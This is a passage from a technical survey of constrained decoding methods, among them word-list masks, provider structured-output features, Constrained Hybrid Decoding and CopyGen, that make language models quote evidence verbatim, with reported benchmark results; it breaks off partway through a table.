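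The loss of negation is more serious, because standard stop-word lists also include "not". If the evidence is "The company did not recall the pump", the bank contains "company", "recall" and "pump". The model can then write "company recall pump" but can't negate it, so the mask blocks the grounded answer and permits its opposite. The researchers don't say why they removed stop words. They may have wanted to shorten the list in the GPT prompts, but leaving stop words out of a real mask has little benefit.

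Yes-or-no questions may be a problem for a word list drawn from the evidence, because encyclopedia articles seldom contain "yes", and "no" is usually a stop word. *HotpotQA* (2018) sampled 100 answers from its dataset and found that six were yes or no. At that rate, the 200 test questions would include about 12 such answers, more than the ten that GPT-3.5 gained from the word list. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) presents another multi-hop set, in which 31.2% of answers are yes or no.

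Bi and colleagues print a question of this kind, about Derrickson and Wood, as a typical comparison question. They mention no exception for "yes" and "no". Llama 2 70B still got 19 or 20 of the 34 comparison questions right with the mask on, so either most of them asked for a choice between two names, or the program had an exception that the paper leaves out. Adding the two words to the bank would be easy, but they would then be available whatever the evidence contained, and the mask would offer no protection on these questions.

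### What hosted models now let customers enforce

OpenAI was already selling access to a real mask when Bi and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop in May 2025. Its Structured Outputs feature, launched in 2024, makes a model's answer follow a schema supplied by the customer. The answer is in JSON, a text format with named fields, and the schema lists the fields and the kind of value each can take. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that in OpenAI's launch tests, a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4. Anthropic released a test version of the same kind of feature in November 2025 and, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), made it generally available in February 2026. Google's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature for the Gemini models.

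Customers mostly use schemas to control the form of an answer, but a schema can also contain the evidence. The simplest way is to list the permitted values of a field. For the pump question these would be 1998 and 2004, which rules out 2001 however the model splits it into tokens. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema and 120,000 characters for all its names and values together. A field with more than 250 values can hold only 15,000 characters. A customer could therefore list about 250 sentences of up to 480 characters each, enough for a short document.

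OpenAI also accepts regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, which can restrict an answer to a list of words. For a bank of three words, the pattern would be `(pump|replaced|1998)( (pump|replaced|1998))*`, which matches one or more words from the bank, separated by spaces. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how a customer can also supply a full grammar for the text that a model sends to an outside tool, and uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples. So the obstacle that forced Bi and colleagues to rely on an instruction has largely gone, at least for small banks. OpenAI may reject a grammar that is too complex, but it doesn't publish a limit on the number of words.

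Other providers offer less control or weaker guarantees. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* permits simple regular expressions and lists of values, but the model may change the capitalization of a listed value, such as from "Conversation topic 3" to "Conversation Topic 3". The answer is then no longer verbatim, and Anthropic advises customers to ignore capitalization when checking. Google Cloud's *Structured output* supports lists of values but doesn't include regular expressions among the features it enforces. It ignores unsupported parts of a schema without rejecting the request, so a customer could send a word-list pattern and get an unconstrained answer.

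OpenAI also lets developers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens on some models. A large negative bias resembles a mask, while a small one is a soft constraint. OpenAI warns that a suppressed word can still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens, and that a bias on part of a word affects every word containing that part.

Masks built from evidence also add delay. Anthropic has to compile each new schema before the first answer, allows up to 180 seconds for this, and keeps the result for 24 hours. A company that always uses the same order form needs only one compilation, but a system that puts the evidence into the schema needs another for every new set of documents.

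None of these features checks whether a permitted answer is right. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can produce hallucinations. Google Cloud says that in this situation the model answers mainly from its training data. Both companies let the customer allow the model to leave a field empty. Anthropic and OpenAI also note that a refusal or a length limit may result in an answer that doesn't match the schema.

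Citations are a separate feature, described in Anthropic's *Citations*. Anthropic's software divides the supplied documents into sentences, the model marks which sentences support each claim, and the software copies out their text. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the documents, but not that every claim has a citation. It tells customers who extract data this way to check each field for a missing value or citation.

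Anthropic returns an error when a customer requests both a schema and citations. A customer who needs both can get much the same result from the schema alone by numbering the sentences of the evidence, listing the numbers as the permitted values of one field, and having a program look up the text. OpenAI's models fill in the fields in the order of the schema, so OpenAI's customers can also choose whether the model selects its evidence before it answers, as in ReClaim, or afterwards, as in GopherCite.

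## Constrained Hybrid Decoding: free text with guaranteed quotations

A word list like STOC-TOT's applies to the whole answer, so it blocks many good sentences along with the bad ones. Constrained Hybrid Decoding leaves most of the answer free and applies a span constraint only inside square brackets. For the pump question, the model could write "Engineers replaced it in [1998]". The mask guarantees that "1998" comes from the logbook, but it doesn't constrain the other words.

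Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They developed it at the University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect with aircraft maintenance in mind. Mechanics must follow approved manuals, and a paraphrased instruction may not comply with them.

The Constrained Hybrid Decoding paper reports no known earlier work that made exact quotation a decoding rule in answers mixing free text and quotations. GopherCite, ReClaim and *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) come close. The last of these uses constrained decoding to copy selected passages before the model writes its text. All three keep quotations separate from claims, whereas Constrained Hybrid Decoding allows a quotation to be part of a sentence.

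### The bracket switch

The model starts in a free mode with no mask. The mask switches on when the model produces an opening bracket and off when it produces a closing one. The model can do this several times in one answer and quote a different passage each time. Only the prompt encourages it to open a bracket, by asking it to put extracted evidence inside brackets.

Let $S$ be the tokens written since the opening bracket, $C$ the supplied passages and $V$ the model's vocabulary. The set of valid next tokens is

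$$F(S, C) = \{v \in V : S \text{ followed by } v \text{ is a continuous part of some passage in } C\}.$$

The mask then changes the model's raw score $s(v)$ for each token to

$$s'(v) = \begin{cases} s(v) & \text{if } v \in F(S, C) \text{ or } v \text{ is the closing bracket,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Right after the opening bracket, $S$ is empty, so $F$ contains every token in the evidence, and "Engineers replaced it in [2004]" passes.

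The model can close a quotation at any point, even partway through a number that spans several tokens. It can't end the answer inside a quotation, although it may reach the length limit there. When a quotation reaches the end of a passage, $F$ is usually empty because nothing follows. The closing bracket is then the only token allowed, so the program writes it and free text resumes.

The program builds a suffix tree from the evidence, because searching all the passages again at every step would be slow. A suffix is the text from some point to the end, so "in 2004" and "inspected it in 2004" are both suffixes of the logbook entry. Every continuous passage is the beginning of some suffix, so the program starts at the root of the tree and follows the branches that match the quotation so far. The branches at the point it reaches are the valid next tokens. In the logbook's tree, there are two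 branches after "in", 1998 and 2004, but only 1998 after "pump in".

ReClaim's prefix tree makes the model copy whole sentences. A suffix tree lets a quotation begin and end anywhere. This suits a date or a part number, but it also lets the model omit a "not" just before the quoted words.

### One answer, token by token

One of the paper's examples asks on what date the Space Race began. Suppose the evidence is: "The United States announced a satellite on July 29, 1955. The Space Race began on August 2, 1955, when the Soviet Union announced one too." If each day and year is a single token, the answer could develop like this:

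| Text so far | What the mask allows next | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Race began on | Anything (no mask) | [ |
| The Space Race began on [ | Any token in the evidence, or ] | August |
| The Space Race began on [August | 2 or ] | 2 |
| The Space Race began on [August 2 | A comma or ] | A comma |
| The Space Race began on [August 2, | 1955 or ] | 1955 |
| The Space Race began on [August 2, 1955 | A comma or ] | ] |
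| The Space Race began on [August 2, 1955] | Anything (no mask) | A full stop |

The mask blocks "29" after "August", although a word list would allow it. But if the model had started with "July", the mask would have led it to "[July 29, 1955]", which is a verbatim quotation but the wrong date.

The mask can also shorten quotations. The closing bracket is always allowed, so it gains probability whenever the model assigns probability to words that the evidence doesn't contain. Suppose that after "[August" the model gives "29" a probability of 0.50, "2" a probability of 0.30, the closing bracket 0.10 and other tokens the remaining 0.10. If the mask allows only "2" and the closing bracket, the probability of "2" rises to 0.75 and the risk of stopping at "[August]" rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

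### Quoting by instruction and copying for speed

Signé and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. The bracket format comes from *SEMQA*, by Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues at Google (2023). *SEMQA* defined a task for questions with several answers, in which the model has to combine copied passages with free connecting words. The prompt asks the model to copy as much as possible for all factual statements and to put each copied passage in brackets with its source number. No program checks whether the model has copied correctly.

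The format makes answers easier to check. Raters evaluated 100 answers in this style and 100 with ordinary citations at the end of sentences. They spent less than half as long per word on the bracketed answers and judged them better supported. Faster checking helps only if the quotations are genuine, since a reader who trusts the brackets may not look for altered words.

The other method, NEST, copies text without brackets or a mask. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, combine the model's probabilities with a second set drawn from similar contexts in the documents:

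$$p(w) = \lambda\,p_{\text{model}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{documents}}(w).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is lower when the program is more confident in the matches it has found. If it is low enough, the program takes the chosen word and proposes the words that follow it in the document, accepting each with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(w)}{\gamma \max_{u} p(u)}\right).$$

The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.05. A proposed word with a probability of 0.02 would have a 50% chance of being accepted when the model's most likely word has a probability of 0.80. NEST is a soft constraint because this makes copying likely but does not forbid any word.

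NEST saves time by copying several words at once, and it made a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters 1.8 times as fast. Its designers also wanted to make text traceable to its sources, and 33.2% to 95.5% of the tokens were traceable, depending on the model and task. Signé and colleagues regard speed as NEST's main purpose. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), a study of exact reproduction, likewise finds that most recent copying methods aim at speed or quality.

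### The same instruction with and without a mask

The comparison with SEMQA comes close to isolating the effect of the mask. In both conditions, the researchers told the model to put evidence in brackets, gave it one or two in-context examples, and used the same documents, length limits and sampling settings. They don't print the prompts, so the wording may have differed slightly. Sampling also adds some chance variation, which they reduced by averaging two runs. Their version of SEMQA was simpler than the original, which used up to five examples chosen for their similarity to the question.

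They tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-4B, on four sets of questions:

- MedMCQA has 2,816 multiple-choice questions on medicine. The evidence averages only five tokens, so it apparently consists of the answer options.
- MESAQA has 2,999 medical questions with free-form answers and evidence averaging 831 tokens.
- QuoteSum, the collection made for SEMQA, contributed 451 questions with human answers that quote several passages.
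- SEMAeroSQuAD has 1,420 questions on aviation and space. The researchers took them from an existing set, SQuAD 2.0, and had Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around each short answer. They ran this set once with only the right passage and once with four distractors added.

Their main measure, Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy, is the share of bracketed quotations that appear verbatim in the evidence. With $N$ quotations $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and $C_i$ for the passages supplied with the question that $s_i$ answers,

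$$\text{EFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \text{ is a continuous part of some passage in } C_i].$$

Each entry below gives the score for the instruction alone, then the score with the mask.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.736 → 0.999 | 0.628 → 0.981 | 0.964 → 1.000 |
| MESAQA | 0.795 → 1.000 | 0.371 → 0.992 | 0.624 → 1.000 |
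| QuoteSum | 0.867 → 1.000 | 0.793 → 0.984 | 0.939 → 0.998 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, right passage only | 0.962 → 1.000 | 0.763 → 0.983 | 0.958 → 1.000 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, with distractors | 0.933 → 0.999 | 0.747 → 0.986 | 0.941 → 1.000 |

On MESAQA, almost two thirds of Mistral-Nemo's quotations differed from the documents when it had only the instruction, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with the mask. The mask solves the problem for all three models, but the error rate without it depends heavily on the model and the questions. In the test on clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 made no copying errors without a mask, so it would gain little from one.

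### Exact quotations are not better chosen

The researchers also compared the quotations with the reference answers. These scores are averages over the four question sets, without the distractors. ROUGE-L here compares the wording of the whole answer with a reference.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.374 → 0.368 | 0.447 → 0.445 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.241 → 0.284 | 0.475 → 0.473 | 0.435 → 0.444 |
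| Qwen3-4B | 0.328 → 0.326 | 0.516 → 0.492 | 0.472 → 0.461 |

Making nearly every quotation genuine hardly changed F1 for two models and lowered it for the third. Exact match rose for Llama and Mistral-Nemo, but mostly because of MedMCQA, where Mistral-Nemo's score rose from 0.309 to 0.415. Those two models' MedMCQA results are also the only statistically significant improvements over SEMQA that the researchers report for quotations. If the evidence in MedMCQA is just a list of options, the mask makes the model copy its chosen option exactly, which has little to do with finding evidence in a document.

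Without MedMCQA, average F1 falls by 0.024 for Llama, 0.038 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.028 for Qwen3. Exact match still rises, but only by 0.022 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.003 for the other two.

Part of the fall in F1 probably doesn't matter. The reference answers in MESAQA are free-form sentences, so an altered quotation can share more words with them than an exact one does. Misquotations also get partial credit under F1. When asked who could now become an air traffic controller, Qwen3, given only the instruction, put "anyone in the general public" in brackets, although the document has only "anyone".

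The fall on the aviation questions is harder to dismiss, because their reference answers are passages from the documents. Mistral-Nemo's F1 fell from 0.618 to 0.541 with the right passage alone, and from 0.516 to 0.390 with distractors. Its quotations were still 98.6% verbatim with distractors, but the mask allows text from the distractors just as it allows text from the right passage.

Yeginbergen and colleagues found much larger gains from a mask in most of their tests. But their system required a quotation after every claim, while a model that only had instructions could leave it out. On the biomedical questions, their prompted models named the right document but gave no quotation about 13% of the time. Constrained Hybrid Decoding never forces the model to quote, so it can't produce that kind of gain.

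Changing the examples did improve the choice of quotations on QuoteSum. Schuster and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 model four in-context examples, and choosing ones similar to the question rather than at random raised the F1 score for quoted text from 57.1 to 62.1 out of 100. On the same collection, the mask lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The models and exact formulas differ, so the figures don't show which remedy works better. But they are consistent with examples influencing what the model quotes and the mask ensuring that it copies the text correctly.

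Results from DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model, also show that exact copying was not the main difficulty. DistilBERT predicts where in the passage the answer starts and ends instead of writing text. On the aviation questions with the right passage, it had an exact-match score of 0.662, against 0.400 for the best language model with a mask. It may have had an unfair advantage, because its training questions came from an earlier version of SQuAD that SQuAD 2.0 incorporates. It also led on QuoteSum, with 0.559 against 0.362. On MedMCQA, where a model needs medical knowledge to choose between the options, it scored only 0.022.

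With NEST, by contrast, an average of 91.3% to 99.0% of copied passages were verbatim, but their exact match was only 0.040 to 0.095. In the air traffic controller example, it wrote "anyone" itself and copied fragments such as "of experience" from the document. A system can score well on Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy by copying words that have nothing to do with the answer.

### Fluency and delay

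The mask has little effect on how closely whole answers resemble the references. ROUGE-L fell by 0.002 for Llama and 0.011 for Qwen3, and rose by 0.009 for Mistral-Nemo, again because of MedMCQA. These scores don't directly measure how well an answer reads. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the answers, though they say this would be useful. In the earlier study by Schuster and colleagues, raters found PaLM 2's bracketed answers slightly less fluent than its ordinary ones, but bracketed answers by human writers were almost perfectly fluent, so the format need not make an answer awkward.

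The mask has a larger effect on speed. On MESAQA, an answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the mask and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it. Signé and colleagues consider a few seconds acceptable in maintenance work, and say the delay grows with the number of quotations.

In the paper's own figures, the length of the evidence appears to be the bigger factor. On the aviation questions with one passage, the mask added between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. With four distractor passages as well, it added about 3.5 seconds on the same questions. That is 12 to 19 times as much extra time, for evidence five times as long if the distractors were about as long as the right passage.

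This is what one would expect from a simple suffix tree that stores every suffix in full. Such a tree has up to $n(n+1)/2$ entries for $n$ tokens, so a text five times as long can have about 25 times as many entries. A compact suffix tree grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The paper doesn't say which kind the program builds, but if it is the simple kind, much of the delay is avoidable. An airline could also build the trees for its manuals in advance, because the trees depend on the documents and the tokenizer but not on the question.

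Averaged over the question sets, NEST took between 2.9 and 4.6 seconds per answer, at least as long as the masked method and more than twice as long as the instruction alone. These models are far smaller than the one NEST had sped up, so there was less time to save.

### Questions without an answer

About a quarter of the aviation questions have no answer in the passage, and the prompt told the models to write "No answer" for these. The models decided correctly whether to answer 82.4% to 87.6% of the time with the mask and 84.9% to 88.0% without it. The researchers describe the models' ability to abstain as strong and conclude that the mask doesn't reduce it.

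Always answering would be right 75.4% of the time, however, so these scores say little about abstention. The paper also gives recall, which here is the share of answerable questions that the model answered. From the two figures, one can work out how many unanswerable questions it declined:

$$\text{share declined} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.754 \times \text{recall}}{0.246}.$$

The mask made little difference to how often Llama and Qwen3 declined unanswerable questions, but it made Mistral-Nemo clearly more likely to answer them. Llama declined about 58% without the mask and 57% with it, Qwen3 56% and 55%, and Mistral-Nemo 41% and 30%. When the researchers added distractors, Mistral-Nemo with the mask declined only about 21%.

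None of the models abstained reliably. If a model answers an unanswerable question with the mask on and opens a bracket, it will still produce a genuine quotation, which may make the answer look better supported than it is.

### What can still go wrong

The few quotations that were not verbatim seem to come from the way the tokenizer handles brackets. A vocabulary can contain tokens that combine a bracket with a letter, such as "[S". If the model generates one of these, the program doesn't recognize it as an opening bracket, and the mask stays off. The model then generates the quotation without the constraint, though it looks like any other bracketed quotation to the reader.

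The researchers dealt with the same problem at the closing bracket by also accepting "]." and "],". For the opening bracket, they suggest adding special tokens to the vocabulary and training the model to use them. It might be simpler to forbid the combined tokens in free text, so that the model has to produce the bracket as a separate token.

Text outside the brackets is a much larger gap. The model answer to the Space Race question in SEMAeroSQuAD reads "The Space Race began on [ August 2, 1955 ]", followed by an unbracketed clause about a Soviet announcement of a satellite. That clause is also a factual claim but, like the claims in GopherCite, it isn't constrained by the mask. Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy wouldn't count an error there because it measures only bracketed text, and a model that quoted very little could still get a perfect score. For the intended use in maintenance, a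 program would also need to check that every important number and instruction is in brackets.

The model also chooses which passage to quote. Signé and colleagues guarantee that the model copies evidence exactly, but not the reasoning that connects a quotation to the question. The mask checks only one token ahead, so it can't prevent the model from choosing a probable opening that leads into the wrong passage.

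Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *RetroLLM*, using a similar mask that covered an entire collection of documents. The quotations usually began well, but their relevance to the question dropped sharply within the first 13 tokens, because the model had already generated words that continued only in an irrelevant document. When they limited the mask to relevant documents, the drop was much smaller.

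They then made the system look further ahead. A separate program rates the relevance $R(w)$ of stretches of text $w$ in the documents, and each token $v$ that the mask permits receives a bonus for the best stretch it could lead to:

$$s'(v) = s(v) + \lambda \max_{w \in W(v)} R(w).$$

$W(v)$ is the set of stretches the model can still reach by choosing $v$, and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the bonus. In the Space Race example, a good relevance rating would favour "August" over "July" at the first token, before the mask restricted the model to one of the dates.

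## CopyGen: learning when to start and stop copying

Constrained Hybrid Decoding guarantees that a quotation matches the documents, but the model can end the quotation at any point. A contract clause that stops halfway or runs on into the next clause is unusable, even though it is verbatim. *When Copying Is Hard* (October 2026) presents CopyGen, which adds three small trained networks to a language model to control when it starts copying, how far it copies and where it stops. CopyGen is a soft constraint, so it can't guarantee that a passage is verbatim.

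### Four copying tasks

The researchers built a test from three kinds of real document and one kind of invented text:

- Contracts (141 test questions) come from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model has to extract the clauses under certain headings and return them in JSON.
- Scientific articles (145) come from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers. The prompt gives the opening words of a passage, and the model has to return the whole passage.
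- Code (229) comes from open-source Python projects. The model briefly explains a block of code and then quotes it.
- Random strings (250) imitate private encryption keys, which are long runs of letters, digits and symbols. The model has to copy the whole string.

The test scores outputs by exact match, ignoring harmless differences in spacing and blank lines. The prompt always specifies which passage to copy, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses its evidence.

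One sample reference answer, from a contract, has a stray document number, "201380721_5", in the middle of a sentence, apparently from a page footer, and a model that sensibly left it out would fail. Another, from a scientific article, omits the citation "[33]" that appears in the source, so an exact copy of the source text would also fail.

### Drift and overrun

The researchers describe two main errors. In drift, the model copies the right passage but replaces a token with a similar one. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote "Ipv" when copying a random string that contained "IPv". In an overrun, the model keeps copying after the passage should have ended. They also trace a case of the opposite error, in which the model stopped after the first sentence of a longer laboratory procedure.

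They explain these errors with the source margin. If $x$ is the next token in the source and $s(v)$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, the margin is

$$\Delta = s(x) - \max_{v \neq x} s(v).$$

Greedy decoding continues to copy as long as the margin is positive. The margin is large for most correctly copied tokens. Errors usually occur when two tokens are nearly tied, with the correct token's margin just below zero when the model drifts and the unwanted token's margin just above zero when it overruns.

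Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, offer a possible reason why models lose their place. Models seem to find the next token partly by looking for text similar to what they have just written, which is unreliable when a text repeats itself. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy repetitive strings and lists of numbers, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. They turned extended reasoning off or down for three models, which may have lowered the scores. Contracts and code also repeat many phrases, though far less than these strings do.

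### Copying to save time

CopyGen builds on methods that copy from documents only to save time. One of them is LLMA, developed at Microsoft and described in *Inference with Reference* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023). LLMA searches the documents for the last few tokens of the output. When it finds a match, it copies the tokens that follow and has the model check them in a single step. It keeps the copied tokens that come before the first one greedy decoding would not have chosen. In the paper's example, the output "from the" matches a web page, LLMA copies "pancreases cows or pigs. Pork", and only "Pork" fails the check. LLMA made Llama models two to three times as fast.

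*CopySpec* (Dumitru, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, in which three matching tokens trigger a copy of ten. The method made models up to 2.35 times as fast at summarizing news.

Both methods keep a copied token only if its margin is positive, so they produce the same text as greedy decoding, including any drift or overrun. In the tests of exact copying, they scored the same as ordinary decoding on all four tasks.

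### How CopyGen corrects the margins

CopyGen also copies a passage and has the model check it, but it adjusts the margins before deciding what to keep. It works like this:

1. The program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the run has fewer than five tokens, the model writes its next token as usual.
2. A trigger network decides whether to copy. It receives the length of the match and the model's internal state, the numbers from which the model calculates its scores.
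3. A length network proposes how many tokens to copy. If the matching run occurs in several places, the program considers a passage from each.
4. The model reads the proposed passage, and the program calculates the margin $\Delta_k$ of each token.
5. A correction network produces a number $b_k$ between −8 and 8 for each token, using the margin and the model's internal state at that point.
6. The program keeps the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero. If it has several passages to choose from, it takes the one with the most tokens kept.
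7. If no token passes, the program applies the same kind of correction to the scores of the tokens that could come next in the source. The model then writes the token with the highest score.

The number of tokens kept is

$$a = \max\{L : \Delta_k + b_k > 0 \text{ for all } k \le L\}.$$

Suppose the pump logbook has another entry, "Engineers painted the casing in 2006", and the instruction is to copy only the first entry. The model has written "Engineers replaced the pump in", which matches five tokens if each word is one token. The length network proposes the next nine tokens, counting the full stop. The numbers below are invented.

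| Proposed text | Strongest rival | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2001 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| and inspected it in 2004. | Various | 5 or more | 0 | 5 or more | Yes |
| Engineers | End of answer | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.4 | No |
| painted | repaired | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | No, because it follows a rejected token |

LLMA would reject 1998, and the model would write 2001. CopyGen keeps seven tokens and ends at the full stop. The model's uncorrected scores still favor continuing with "Engineers", but the correction in step 7 lowers that token's score, so the answer ends.

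A fixed correction couldn't prevent both errors. Adding 1 to every margin would correct the error at 1998 but let "Engineers" through, while subtracting 1 would stop the overrun but not the drift. In tests, adding 1 raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three kinds of real document from 57.97% to only 59.45%, compared with 72.87% with learned corrections.

CopyGen can't help with the first five tokens of a passage, because it has no match to work from. If ending the answer is the model's first choice at the start of a step, CopyGen lets it end, so it can prevent an early stop only inside a passage it has already proposed. This makes long proposals useful. With Qwen3-8B on scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median number kept was 140.

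Other research supports using the model's internal state to decide when to copy. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that methods like LLMA often start copying because of an accidental match. They trained small probes on the internal state to recognize when the model was about to copy. The probes scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. However, they aimed to make copying faster, not more accurate.

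### What the training contributes

The language model itself stays unchanged. The researchers trained the networks separately for each task, on between 658 and 2,250 solved examples. Most tokens in a passage are easy to copy and would dominate the training, so each token's margin receives the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y\Delta}},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a token inside the passage and −1 for one beyond its end. In the logbook example, 1998 has a weight of 0.60 and "Engineers" 0.65, while a token inside the passage with a margin of 5 has a weight of only 0.007.

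With CopyGen, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.97% over the four tasks. The average fell to 63.67% without the weighting and to 60.47% without the corrections. Ordinary decoding averaged 60.28%, so nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the corrections. Replacing the length network with fixed lengths lowered accuracy only to 74.32% but cut the speed by more than half.

### Comparison with a mask

The researchers also tested a rule-based mask that applies a span constraint modelled on PICARD, a program that keeps database queries grammatical. Another baseline, Longest-Copy, copies the longest matching continuation without having the model check it. The table shows exact-match scores in percent, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B.

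| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, LLMA or CopySpec | 13.71 | 62.30 | 76.86 | 54.53 | 51.85 |
| Rule-based mask | 0.00 | 62.53 | 89.37 | 54.53 | 51.61 |
| Longest-Copy | 0.00 | 12.41 | 92.87 | 0.00 | 26.32 |
| CopyGen | 23.64 | 86.44 | 82.68 | 88.40 | 70.29 |

The mask averages slightly less than ordinary decoding only because it scored zero on contracts. On the other three tasks, ordinary decoding averages 64.6%, the mask 68.8% and CopyGen 85.8%.

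The mask did better than CopyGen on code, mostly because of Qwen3-4B. That model scored 54.15% with ordinary decoding, 55.02% with CopyGen and 84.28% with the mask.

Surprisingly, the mask didn't help with random strings, although a span constraint should rule out a slip such as "Ipv". Most of the errors may have come from stopping in the wrong place, which this kind of mask can't prevent, or the mask may often have been inactive. The paper describes the mask too briefly to tell.

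### Why the mask fails inside JSON

The researchers attribute the zero on contracts to the need to place clauses inside JSON strings. This is a problem because the JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), doesn't allow a string to contain a line break, a quotation mark or a backslash in its ordinary form. Each needs an escape code, which for a line break is usually a backslash followed by the letter n.

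In one of the sample contracts, the heading "10.12. CHOICE OF LAW." is followed by a line break and then the clause, which begins "THE LOAN DOCUMENTS". A correct JSON answer needs a backslash after the heading to escape the line break. A mask that allows only literal copying blocks the backslash and allows the raw line break, which makes the JSON invalid. The mask would also have to switch off for field names such as "governing_law_clause", which the answer needs but the contract doesn't contain.

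This should be easy to avoid. A program could insert the escape codes into the contract before building the mask, or the model could copy the clauses as plain text and a program could then write the JSON. The researchers don't report testing either fix, and their result shows a weakness of literal matching more than of masks in general.

Escape codes probably cause trouble for CopyGen too. A backslash interrupts the match with the source, and copying can resume only after five more matching tokens. This may partly explain why CopyGen reached only 23.64% on contracts.

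### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Fine-tuning with LoRA did much better than CopyGen alone. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The fine-tuned models averaged 91.3% over the four tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original models with CopyGen. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raised the average to 95.2%.

Contracts improved most, from 13.7% to 95.0% with fine-tuning alone. A few hundred examples can hardly have taught the models to copy from scratch, so most of the original failures probably came from not knowing the format, such as how to write a clause inside JSON. The researchers conclude that exact copying is a problem of control during decoding. Their fine-tuning results suggest that, for real documents, showing the model what the task requires matters at least as much.

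With fine-tuned models, CopyGen added 14.4 points on random strings but only 0.4 on average for the three kinds of real document. It still made the models much faster. Training CopyGen used 43% to 60% less graphics memory than fine-tuning and took about the same time or slightly less.

Fine-tuning also has limits. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to copy strings made up of only two different symbols, and it still made many errors, though some of the test strings were about four times as long as any in the training data.

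### Speed and unfamiliar documents

CopyGen generated an average of 901 tokens per second, compared with 59 for ordinary decoding. Much of the gain comes from random strings, because the program can copy very long stretches of them at once. On the code task, which includes a written explanation, the speed rose only from 58 to 91.

The gain is also smaller in software that already runs models efficiently. In two such systems, vLLM and SGLang, CopyGen made Qwen3-8B about 5.7 times as fast on average, but only about three times as fast on real documents and 1.2 times on code.

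To see whether the networks work on unfamiliar documents, the researchers trained them on two of the three real tasks and tested them on the other. The table gives exact match in percent.

| Model and test documents | Ordinary decoding | CopyGen, trained on other tasks | CopyGen, trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, contracts | 16.31 | 16.31 | 34.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, articles | 77.24 | 85.52 | 86.21 |
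| Qwen3-8B, code | 80.35 | 94.76 | 96.51 |
| Ministral-8B, contracts | 19.15 | 21.28 | 22.70 |
| Ministral-8B, articles | 41.38 | 68.97 | 88.28 |
| Ministral-8B, code | 96.07 | 96.07 | 96.51 |

The corrections learned on other documents carried over well to articles and, for Qwen3-8B, to code. They did little or nothing for contracts, so a law firm would need to train on contracts. It might not need many examples, since Qwen3-8B still averaged 70.88% over the four tasks with a tenth of the training data.

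### Larger models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, averaged 82.46% without CopyGen. It copied 99.20% of the random strings and 97.38% of the code correctly, but only 77.24% of the article passages and 56.03% of the contract clauses. Its score on articles was the same as that of Qwen3-8B with ordinary decoding. It evidently has little trouble with long strings alone, and its remaining errors are more likely to involve the format or the end of a passage.

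GPT-4.1-nano averaged 65.01% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 72.77%. Both are older, low-cost models, although the paper calls all three "frontier" models, so their scores are little evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

With CopyGen, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B each averaged about 77%, more than the two low-cost models but less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With fine-tuning as well, all three small models scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison favours the small models because they had hundreds of training examples from the same tasks, while the large ones had only a prompt. CopyGen needs access to the model's internal state, so a customer can't add it to a model that runs on another company's servers.

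### The wording of the prompt

The researchers also tested whether CopyGen depended on the prompt wording used in training. They wrote two paraphrases of each instruction and a version that asked for the answer between special tags. Each entry below gives Qwen3-8B's exact-match score with ordinary decoding, then with CopyGen.

| Task | Original wording | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | Answer in tags |
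|---|---|---|---|---|
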